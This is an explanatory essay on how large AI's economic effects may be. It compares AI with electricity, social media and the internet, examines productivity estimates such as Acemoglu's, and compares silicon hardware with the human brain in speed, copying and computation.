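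But "AI as Normal Technology" is much firmer about the pace of AI's effects than about their size. Its thesis is also compatible with a much smaller effect than electricity's, because it counts both electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though electricity raised productivity far more. Narayanan's slides use the internet as a model for AI at work: it is now part of most office jobs, ruined a few professions, helped people in the rest, and raised productivity only slightly.

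### Would self-improving AI be different?

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". His main disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Electricity never improved itself, so if this happens, the history of dynamos may be a poor guide to AI. Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned this possibility.

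They answered that self-improving AI wouldn't change their conclusion, because some of the limits on AI lie outside the system and can't be removed by improving its design. A model that rewrote itself overnight would still need data that comes only from real-world use, and a hospital would still want evidence that it was safe. They also think that researchers are nowhere near building self-improving AI. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, one of their essays from August 2026, rests on two case studies, which are weak evidence for how long that will remain true.

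The reply is convincing about hospitals but less so about AI companies. A company that develops AI is the first to use its own models. It needs no regulator's permission to let its agents run experiments, its staff understand the tools, and it profits directly if the research goes faster. AI research probably has lower barriers to adopting AI than any other industry. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to AI companies only if a shortage of real-world data, or of some other external input, slows their research. That is a claim about how machines learn, and the history of factories offers little evidence about it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone builds AI that can improve itself.

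Alexander also argues that there is no reason to think evolution stopped at the highest possible level of intelligence, so AI could far exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor object that human ability depends mostly on tools rather than biology, and that people with AI tools will improve too. They therefore predict that AI won't greatly outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The point about tools is fair, but AI tools help people keep up only while a person using an AI system does better than the system alone.

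### Fast harm and slow benefits

Some critics accept that AI is changing the economy slowly but still reject calling it a "normal" technology. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in May 2026 that the economic figures so far looked like those of an ordinary general-purpose technology. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their developers don't foresee. In his view, this makes AI abnormal and could justify government limits on what companies release.

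In their answer, Kapoor and Narayanan granted that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case about misuse therefore rests on other grounds. They think that defenders can use AI too, and that governments should strengthen defences across society because, without anything like enriched uranium to control, they can't keep the technology scarce for long. Their concession limits the comparison with electricity. The four stages slow down anyone who needs the cooperation of customers, colleagues and regulators, but a criminal doesn't need it, so AI could do great damage even in a year when productivity figures were flat.

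Another critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that diffusion may be slow but thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A slow change could still be different in kind, but the claim is hard to test, and the economic record has no evidence for or against it. Writers in the humanities also disagree about the word "normal". Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The education writer Audrey Watters, by contrast, gave a talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026).

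### What would prove the thesis wrong

A theory that fits both fast and slow adoption, and both large and small effects, is hard to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding this in the guide, where they call their thesis a very weak claim that is "almost tautological" to many readers. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. But a forecaster who says that change will take decades should be able to say how much change by 2035 would count against that forecast, even if it is reasonable not to invent details about 2045.

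The joint statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build such a system in a laboratory by making language models larger, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the world. If strong AGI arrived gradually, that wouldn't refute their view.

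The next few years may not do much to show which camp is right, because ordinary growth until 2029 would fit both camps' predictions. The statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. All the signatories thought that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, so they rejected the lower end of the small-scale view. They also all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that most people would still have jobs early that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed only narrowly. As of that November, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

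The time between AI gaining an ability and people using it routinely should be a better test of this view than economic growth over the same period. If offices take twenty years to reorganise around what AI can do today, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the speed limits. If that gap shrinks to two years across many industries, including heavily regulated ones, the limits are weak, and the comparison with electricity will have failed long before people can agree on whether strong AGI exists.

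## The case that AI is no bigger than the internet or social media

People who hold the small-scale view expect AI to matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone, even after offices and hospitals have finished reorganising around it. They predict new giant companies, new habits and a few ruined trades, in an economy that grows at much the same pace as before. How modest this forecast is depends on how much those earlier technologies changed. Social media is a good place to start because it is the smallest of them and economists have run large experiments on it.

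### What Facebook is worth to its users

Social media hardly shows up in output statistics, because its users pay nothing. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) reports that the information sector made up about 4 to 5% of the American economy in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier. The researchers instead measured consumer surplus, which is the gap between the most someone would pay for a thing and its price. If you would pay $100 for shoes that cost $70, your surplus is $30. If a service is free, your surplus is the full amount you would have paid for it.

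Researchers asked each person in a representative sample of American Facebook users whether they would rather keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for one sum, set somewhere between $1 and $1,000. They carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200 and checked that those who took the money stayed off Facebook, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the margins of error are wide enough that the fall could be due to chance.

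A larger survey asked about losing whole categories of service for a year. The median answer in 2017 was $322 for all social media, $3,648 for online maps, $8,414 for email and $17,530 for search engines. These figures are rough, because nobody had to act on their answers and many people need a search engine for their job. The median for all social media was also lower than the one for Facebook alone in the first experiment, probably because the survey covered internet users in general and no money changed hands. Still, the median for search engines was more than fifty times the median for social media, so saying that AI is "as big as the internet" is a far larger claim than saying it is "as big as social media".

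*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found higher figures for Facebook. The median user wanted $100 to leave for four weeks, and the average was $180.

Such sums can be compared with the economy by multiplying the value per user per year by the number of users, then dividing by gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output in a year. Facebook had about 172 million users in the United States, and American GDP in those years was roughly $20 trillion. At $322 each, those users get $55 billion of value a year, or about 0.3% of GDP. The table uses the same user and GDP totals throughout.

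| Estimate | Value per user a year | Total for the US | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All social media, median, 2017 | $322 | $55 billion | 0.3% |
| Facebook, median, 2016 | $582 | $100 billion | 0.5% |
| Facebook, median, 2018 | $1,300 | $224 billion | 1.1% |
| Facebook, average, 2018 | $2,340 | $402 billion | 2.0% |

The average is in principle the right figure for calculating a total, since the median ignores how much the keenest users want, but a few people who name enormous sums can inflate the average. *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, reports a later survey, run in 2022, of nearly 40,000 Facebook users in 13 countries. It values Facebook at $137 billion a year to Americans, again about 0.5% of GDP, and ten popular digital services together, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, at about 6% of the 13 countries' GDP. Five of the paper's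 eight authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, at the time of the research.

All these studies also ask people to imagine giving up a service while everyone else keeps it. Someone who gives up WhatsApp this way loses touch with her friends, and much of the sum she asks for compensates her for that. If everyone lost WhatsApp on the same day, they would go back to text messages. Adding up individual answers could therefore overstate what a service is worth to a whole country.

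Even the highest figure in the table is small compared with the industrial revolution. Facebook launched in 2004. If it was worth 2% of GDP by 2018, counting that value in the statistics would have raised annual growth by about 0.14 percentage points.

### Attention and politics

Allcott and colleagues also studied how Facebook affects people. They recruited 2,844 American users through Facebook ads that didn't mention the study's topic. They selected the 58% who were willing to deactivate their accounts for less than $102 and paid a random subset of them to do so for the four weeks ending just after the 2018 midterm elections.

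Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day. People spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy. They also became happier by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a hundred people to about 54th from the bottom. Several weeks later they still used the Facebook app 23% less than those who had stayed, and leaving had cut the price they asked for a further month away by 13%. People wanted $100 to give up something they were slightly better off without, which is a reason to be careful with the dollar figures above. Allcott and colleagues think people do overvalue Facebook, but not by enough to cancel its value.

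In a second, much larger experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of them to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one. The longer break improved mood by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users, though the Instagram result could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. By comparison, the average psychological treatment has an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations.

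The drop in polarisation did not recur. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), which covers the political side of the same experiment, found effects close to zero on polarisation and voter turnout. Another experiment in 2020 left people on Facebook but cut the content they saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable change in any of eight attitudes among 23,377 users.

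These are good experiments, but they measure what happens when one person leaves for a few weeks while their neighbours still use Facebook and politicians still campaign on it. Paying a few thousand people not to drive for six weeks would likewise reveal little about how cars changed cities. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the two economists who led the research, says in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn’t budge* that the platforms may have added to polarisation in earlier years.

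Small effects per person can also matter in total. In 2010 Facebook showed 61 million American users a message encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the message increased turnout by about 60,000 people directly and another 280,000 through their friends. That was under half a percent of the votes cast, but 537 votes in Florida decided the presidency in 2000.

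Social media looks largest when measured by attention. In the mid-2010s the average user spent 50 minutes a day, about 5% of waking life, on Facebook and its sister services, though estimates of social media's value are at most 2% of GDP and usually much lower. Its political effects are still disputed. If AI mattered only as much as social media, economists could mostly ignore it, but schools and election officials would still have to deal with it.

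### "Only" as big as the internet

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the best-known proponent of the view that AI is no bigger than the internet. In Farnam Street's interview *Benedict Evans*, he says AI is "only the biggest thing since the iPhone" and calls this the centrist position. Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going* describes his most controversial opinion as being that AI is as big a deal as the internet or mobile phones, but no bigger.

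Evans (2025), in *AI eats the world*, expects AI to affect jobs and productivity about as much as earlier platform shifts did, and to be "just software" in ten years. He bases this on the history of computing, in which he counts a platform shift every ten to fifteen years: mainframes, personal computers, the web, smartphones and now generative AI. Each time, investment and new companies moved to the new platform, and many early leaders disappeared. Firms in other industries first used it to automate obvious tasks and only later built new things with it. People said each time that the latest shift was different. Evans thinks they were generally right, because every shift is different, but that there could still be a bubble.

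AI would still be important if it only matched the internet. Computers and the internet brought a boom around 2000 in which American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year, up from about 1.5% before. Ten years at the faster rate would leave workers producing about 16% more per hour than ten years at the slower rate.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, expects a little less of AI. In *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, it doubts that AI will match electricity and calls even the effect of the internet from 1995 to 2020 a very high bar. Its best argument is that going from life offline to a smartphone changed consumers' days far more than going from a search engine to a chatbot. But the way consumers use an industrial technology is a poor guide to its overall effect. Hardly any family in 1830 had a steam engine at home, yet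 steam changed what people wore and where they worked.

The comparison with electricity is also flawed, because ITIF credits electricity with everything that runs on it, from refrigerators to television and computers. By that method, electricity would get credit for the internet and AI too, and no invention could matter more than an earlier one it depends on.

Neither Evans nor ITIF uses social media as the measure of AI's size, and it is hard to find a serious analyst who does. The spending alone makes the comparison awkward. By Evans's figures, four technology companies were spending about $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, more than the world's telecoms companies, while Meta's entire advertising revenue in the 2022 study was $115 billion. Investors clearly expect AI to be a bigger business than Facebook, though they could be wrong.

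### AI as a cultural technology

Readers sometimes count one more argument as support for the small-scale view because it makes AI seem more ordinary. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what other people have written, not an intelligent agent in the making. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and letter writers.

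*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares such models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which also compress more information than anyone could hold. The price of copper, for example, condenses what buyers and sellers know about it into one number, which people can act on without knowing anything about mines. A model similarly condenses a huge body of text and loses detail in the process.

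Farrell and colleagues say that comparing AI to technologies like print and markets makes its potential impact look larger, not smaller. Print helped to bring about the French Revolution, and no modern economy works without markets. They add that some new cultural technologies, such as Wikipedia, have limited effects, and that nobody yet knows whether AI will be one of them. Farrell and Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they call AI another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that has been running for two centuries. On that view AI is part of the industrial revolution, much as the railways were, so the two are hard to compare as separate events.

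The claim that making models larger won't turn them into agents is about what the systems are, and the rest of the case could hold even if that claim is wrong. A system can also have large effects without being an intelligent agent, as a bureaucracy does when it runs an empire.

### The cost of checking

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that we would be lucky if AI did as much for productivity as computers did, and computers produced only one short boom. His scepticism is surprising because he is best known for a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

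He thinks computers and AI automate different things. Computers made calculating and finding information faster, and did both reliably. A spreadsheet can pass on a wrong figure that someone typed in, but it doesn't make up its results. AI produces the memo or the program itself, and its mistakes can look right. Whoever is responsible for the result must then check it, which takes much the same expertise that the AI was supposed to replace. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to face the fact that it had filed a court motion with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers had found.

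Frey calls this the verification tax, and it limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a legal memo takes ten hours to write and an AI system drafts it in a minute, but a lawyer needs four hours to check the draft. She works two and a half times as fast, and even instant drafting would barely increase that. If she has to reconstruct the whole argument, checking takes ten hours and the gain disappears.

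He cites one study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%, in work where a good answer is easy to recognise. In another, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI tools. The contrast fits his argument, but the programmers used tools from early 2025 and the support assistant was older, so neither study shows how much work it takes to check AI output now.

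Offices are also used to work that may contain mistakes, because people make them too. A senior lawyer checks whatever looks odd in a trainee's research rather than repeating all of it, and checks less once the trainee has a good record. The tax should therefore fall as AI becomes more reliable, and it is already low where a machine can do the checking, such as by running tests on a new program. Frey's ceiling holds only if errors stay common and hard to spot. Evans made the same assumption in November 2025, when he saw no sign that errors would go away.

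Frey also says that AI's potential will stay limited "until" courts, insurers and professional rules catch up. This fits the gradual view, because if better rules can remove the bottleneck, the productivity boom is delayed rather than small.

### Acemoglu's arithmetic

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over ten years. He gets this figure from a simple multiplication. When a task becomes cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by the task's share of total costs times the percentage saving. If haircuts made up 1% of the economy and became 20% cheaper to provide, productivity would rise by 0.2%.

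Acemoglu's version for AI runs as follows:

1. AI could do or speed up about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, weighted by pay.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. In those tasks AI would cut labour costs by about 27%, the average result of two early experiments, one on writing and the other the customer support study that Frey cites.
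4. Labour is a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total cost would fall by about 15%.
5. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year.

He then cut the result to 0.55%, because the experiments had covered fairly easy tasks and he expected AI to save less on hard ones.

The inputs were reasonable choices in early 2024, and they described the systems of that time or earlier. The 23% is the most doubtful because it came from a study of computer vision, where a firm has to pay for a system that recognises its own products or parts. A chatbot subscription costs far less. Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate changes in all of them make a large difference to the result.

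| Inputs | Tasks AI could affect | Share profitable | Cost saved | Gain over ten years | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Twice as many tasks profitable | 20% | 46% | 15% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| All three larger | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |
| All three much larger | 80% | 70% | 40% | 22% | 2% |

The last three rows are illustrations, not forecasts. In the third row, no input is more than two and a half times Acemoglu's, but the gain is nine times as large. The fourth row would raise productivity growth from 1% a year to 3%, the lowest rate that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal would call transformative if the historical average is 1%. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it is likely to be unreliable for one this large.

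Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel prize for economics in 2025, and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in 2024. They put a range of published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got between 0.07 percentage points a year, which is Acemoglu's own figure, and 1.24, with a median of 0.68. They also got 0.8 to 1.3 points by analogy with electricity in the 1920s and computers around 2000, but that method assumes that AI resembles those technologies, which is disputed. The median is more useful. It is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, but still close to the half point that Tyler Cowen credits to computers in the late 1990s. The reply therefore seriously weakens the lowest forecasts but does little to weaken Evans's argument.

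Acemoglu's figure is also the closest thing to a serious defence of the literal comparison with social media, though he doesn't present it that way. An AI gain of 0.55 to 0.7% of GDP is about what Facebook is worth to its American users by the middling estimates above, although most of Facebook's value, unlike the AI gain, doesn't appear in GDP.

Acemoglu's formula starts from a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. It also counts only savings on today's production, so it leaves out faster invention, which is central to other models of growth. He made both choices deliberately. Ten years is a short time for new discoveries to reach the economy, and he warned that some new tasks, such as manipulating people online, could raise GDP while making people worse off. But a similar formula would have underestimated electricity in 1900. An economist who multiplied power's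 share of factory costs by the saving from electric motors would have got a small number and missed most of the gain, which came from redesigning factories.

### Phones had known limits

Evans gives the best objection to his own view. He writes that people knew the physical limits of what could happen in the next year with personal computers, the web and smartphones, but with large language models "we don't know how much better this could get". His chart of platform shifts has a question mark over generative AI.

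Evans's history is a good guide to uncertainty about how people will use a new technology, but a much worse guide to what an AI model will be able to do, because none of the four earlier platforms raised that question. In 2007 nobody could be sure which phone apps would succeed, but engineers knew roughly how fast batteries, screens and mobile networks could improve, and nobody had to consider whether a phone might be able to do its owner's job in five years. Evans treats the internet-sized outcome as his base case, which is a weaker claim than saying that AI can't be larger.

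ITIF replies that no sharp line separates today's AI from AI that can do any intellectual task, so the change will be gradual. That may well be true, but a gradual change can still be large, just as a child gradually becomes able to do an adult's work.

AI's unknown limits could also be close. Evans quotes Demis Hassabis's remark that AGI needs several further breakthroughs, and their timing is hard to predict. But when the limits are uncertain, even a small chance of a very large effect can raise the expected effect a lot. Suppose someone sees a 90% chance that AI will be internet-sized and add half a percentage point a year to growth, and a 10% chance that it will add five points. The expected addition is 0.95 points, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. The same calculation would exaggerate the importance of any technology with a grand enough story, such as nuclear power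 in 1954, so the 10% has to be based on evidence about AI itself.

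## How silicon hardware compares with the human brain

For AI to change growth as much as engines did, computers must supply thinking faster, more cheaply or in larger quantities than people can. Those who expect this usually point out that computers run faster than brains, that anyone can copy their software, and that the copies can pool what they learn. Each advantage is real, but some of the figures people quote are physical limits that today's machines fall far short of.

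### Speed

The best-known figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor goes through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second. Light, which processors can use to communicate, travels 2.5 million times as fast. If a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within a hundredth of a second, a brain could be no more than about 60 centimetres across, but a computer could be the size of a dwarf planet.

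Neurons are slow because they depend on chemistry. *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow* explains that sodium ions have to move into a nerve fibre to pass a signal along it, and chemical messengers then take half a millisecond or more to cross the gap to the next neuron.

But comparing one neuron with one processor leaves out how many neurons work at once. Bostrom himself notes that anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred steps in a row. People recognise a face in under a second, so each step must involve an enormous amount of computation, and a chip may need a great many cycles to match one step.

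Fetching data from memory slows AI models down further. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect each other. The brain keeps its equivalent at the connections between neurons, where it uses them, while a computer keeps the weights in separate memory and must fetch them again for every step. According to Lockwood, the B300, a current AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, can perform 2,500 trillion operations a second but fetch only 8 trillion bytes a second.

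Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights of one byte each to produce a token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. A B300 takes 1/80 of a second to fetch those weights, so it can produce at most 80 tokens, or about 60 words, a second. The arithmetic takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

Sixty words a second is about 25 times as fast as people talk, but far less than ten million times. Engineers can go faster by splitting the model across many chips, so that each chip fetches only some of the weights. A chart in NVIDIA's datasheet for Rubin, its next generation of chips, covers speeds of up to 600 tokens a second for each user. Companies more often use much of silicon's speed to serve more people. They have a chip answer a hundred or more people at once and use each weight for all of them before fetching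 the next, which produces far more text in total but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, argues that AI could think 10,000 times faster than people on existing hardware, even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to match one neural spike. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes circuits that hold a brain's whole state in place, and today's AI chips don't work that way. It gives good reason to think that physics allows much faster thinking, but little indication of how fast any model will run in 2030.

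Faster thinking also speeds up a job less when part of the job isn't thinking. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a program's work, the whole program runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. By the same formula, if thinking takes up 90% of the time in a research project and a machine does that part a thousand times faster, the whole project goes only about ten times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before.

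### Copying

Raising and training an accountant takes two decades or more, and the next one takes just as long. Sotala cites estimates from 2010 that raising an American child to 18 cost between $216,000 and $252,000. Copying a digital worker takes very little time, and the only cost is the hardware to run the copy.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, that companies commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen to run one copy. A company that had trained a model on 50,000 chips could use the same chips to run 1,000 copies at 50 chips each, and each copy could serve many people at once. Because every copy benefits from the training, the company can afford to spend billions of dollars on it, far more than any school could spend on one pupil.

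Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this gives AI increasing returns, meaning that twice the input produces more than twice the output. They write output as proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is the computation used to run the model, *T* is the computation used to train it, and *c* measures how well extra training can replace extra running. They think *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, a company that doubles both kinds of computation gets four times the output, because it has twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient. A country that doubles its workforce also gets more inventors, but it can't copy its best-trained worker.

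They accept that more training can replace more running only over a range of perhaps a few factors of ten, and that extra output can push down the price of whatever the copies produce. The formula also assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work. This is reasonable when customers are waiting for answers, but much less so when a thousand copies are already working on the same proof.

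The number of copies also falls if each one needs more hardware. "Thinking" models need more computation for each answer, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that relying on them would reduce how many copies a company can run at once. If a hard task took a hundred times as much computation, the number of copies in the example would fall from 1,000 to ten.

Copies of the same AI model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies are less useful than a thousand equally good people for work that depends on independent judgement. In auditing, for example, a second person is useful partly because she learned the job somewhere else and worries about different things.

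### Pooling what the copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, emphasizes that digital copies can share what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he describes thousands of identical copies that each study different data. Each copy works out how it should change its weights, and then all of them adopt the average of the changes, so every copy benefits from data that only one has seen. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same connections.

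Digital copies of an AI model can share information millions of times more efficiently than people can, according to the abstract of Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 lecture in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. Hinton's reasoning starts from the number of bits exchanged. He says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, in a remark quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A sentence carries only about 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments' *Living with alien beings*, an unofficial summary of another of his lectures.

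On those numbers the advantage would be ten billion to one, but one bit of change to a model's weights is worth less than one bit of a sentence. Someone who hears that mercury is poisonous can use the warning at once, in a kitchen or a laboratory, because she already knows about poison. A model may need many examples and small changes to billions of weights to learn the same thing.

Pooling also partly makes up for slow learning. The largest models train on more than ten thousand times as many words as a person hears or reads by adulthood. Hinton says chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. On these rough numbers, they learn less from each word than people do, but more overall because they can read so much more.

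Copies of a model don't usually pool what they learn at work. Companies normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so helping one hospital doesn't improve the copy at another. The company has to collect the data, if the hospital lets it, and train a new version. Bostrom imagined a billion copies synchronising their memories every hour. The hardware doesn't rule that out, but it would require models that keep learning reliably after release.

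Hinton also explains that digital computers use a lot of power and need precise manufacturing so that a model can be copied to any machine and give the same results. An analogue computer could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, as the brain does. But what it learned would work only on that hardware and would be lost when the hardware broke, so Hinton calls this "mortal" computation. One analogue computer could learn from another only by imitating its outputs, which is slow. Nobody has found a training method for analogue hardware that scales as well as backpropagation, the usual method for digital models. Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, even though it uses more energy.

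Some of the advantages that people credit to silicon would exist without it. Engineers could copy a model and average its weights on a digital computer made of vacuum tubes, though it would be extremely slow and expensive. An analogue silicon chip might be fast and use little power, but nobody could copy the model trained on it. Copying and pooling depend on the computation being digital, whatever the material, while speed, size, energy use and cost depend on silicon or whatever replaces it. A commenter on the post about diffusion argues that today's models work mainly because they are copyable data, and that fast signals matter much less. That is probably right about what AI has achieved so far. But the cost of running a copy depends on the cost of the hardware, so the comparison with the industrial revolution also depends on the price of silicon.

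### How much computation a brain does

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to match a brain. Carlsmith (2020) made the most careful estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts. He counts computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

He gives most weight to estimates that start from the brain's signals. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. On average, each one passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal. Multiplying the three low figures gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the three high ones gives 10^17.

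Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. One method scaled up from a part of the brain that artificial networks can already partly imitate, such as the visual cortex. Another used Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The brain runs on only about 20 watts, which limits how many bits it can erase each second. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that doing so takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

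These are educated guesses. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, says neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and he suspects that the experts he spoke to leaned towards low figures. Earlier estimates that Sotala collected run from 10^11 for an efficiently designed mind to 10^25 for a detailed simulation of a human brain. The highest estimates are for copying how a brain works, but a machine could match what a brain does without copying how it does it.

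### What a one-gigawatt data centre could run

A current data centre shows what Carlsmith's range would mean in practice. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised its estimate for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, by 100,800 B300 chips, 197 megawatts and $7.5 billion. That is about 2 kilowatts and $74,000 per chip, including its share of the other equipment. With cooling and other overheads, which typically add about 30% according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the power comes to about 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

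A site that draws one gigawatt, as much as about a million American homes, could therefore run 400,000 of these chips, which together could perform about 10^21 FLOP per second. The table shows this total divided by each of four estimates for the brain. It assumes that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment lasts five years, and that every chip always runs at top speed.

| FLOP per second to match one brain | Brain-equivalents at the site | Power for each | Electricity per brain-hour | Electricity and equipment per brain-hour |
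|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low) | 100 million | 10 watts | under 0.1 cents | under 1 cent |
| 10^15 (middle) | 1 million | 1 kilowatt | 8 cents | about 76 cents |
| 10^17 (high) | 10,000 | 100 kilowatts | $8 | about $76 |
| 10^21 (unlikely) | 1 | 1 gigawatt | $80,000 | about $760,000 |

The table shows only what hardware would cost if someone had software that could do what a brain does with the given amount of computation. Without that software, a gigawatt data centre would not necessarily do the thinking of a million people, even if it matched their brains in FLOP. Carlsmith notes that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 2020, which is above the top of his main range, and nobody had software that could make it do a person's job. Creating such software also takes much more computation than running it. Training one image classifier that he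 cites took about a billion times as much computation as classifying a single picture.

At the middle estimate, an hour of brain-level computation costs less than any legal wage in a rich country, so firms would have a strong reason to replace people with any system that could do the work. At the high estimate, it costs about twice what an average American worker earns in an hour, so firms would replace people only in well-paid jobs, at least until chips became cheaper. Equipment makes up about 90% of the cost, so cheap electricity alone wouldn't lower it much.

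The energy comparison depends just as heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. The brain runs on 20 watts. Under the low estimate, a data centre can already do the same computation on half that power. Under the middle estimate, it needs 50 times as much power as the brain, and under the high estimate, 5,000 times as much.

Chips rarely reach their top speed. If they average a third of it, every cost in the table triples. Less precise arithmetic lowers the costs, because chips can do it faster. NVIDIA publishes a design for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips. Ten such sites would perform 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the precision used in the table, and about 2 × 10^22 with 4-bit numbers. AI models often work well at lower precision, but nobody knows how much precision a machine would need to match a brain.

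Memory also limits how many different brains the site could hold. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes, so the site has about 115 million gigabytes in total. At one byte per synapse, a brain would take up 100,000 to a million gigabytes, so the site would have room for only about 100 to 1,000 different brains. It could run a million at once only if most of them were copies that shared the same stored weights.

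### Power, memory and chips in 2026

The largest AI data centres have passed a gigawatt of power capacity. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. The 99 sites that Epoch tracks had a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. They typically use only 60 to 80% of that capacity.

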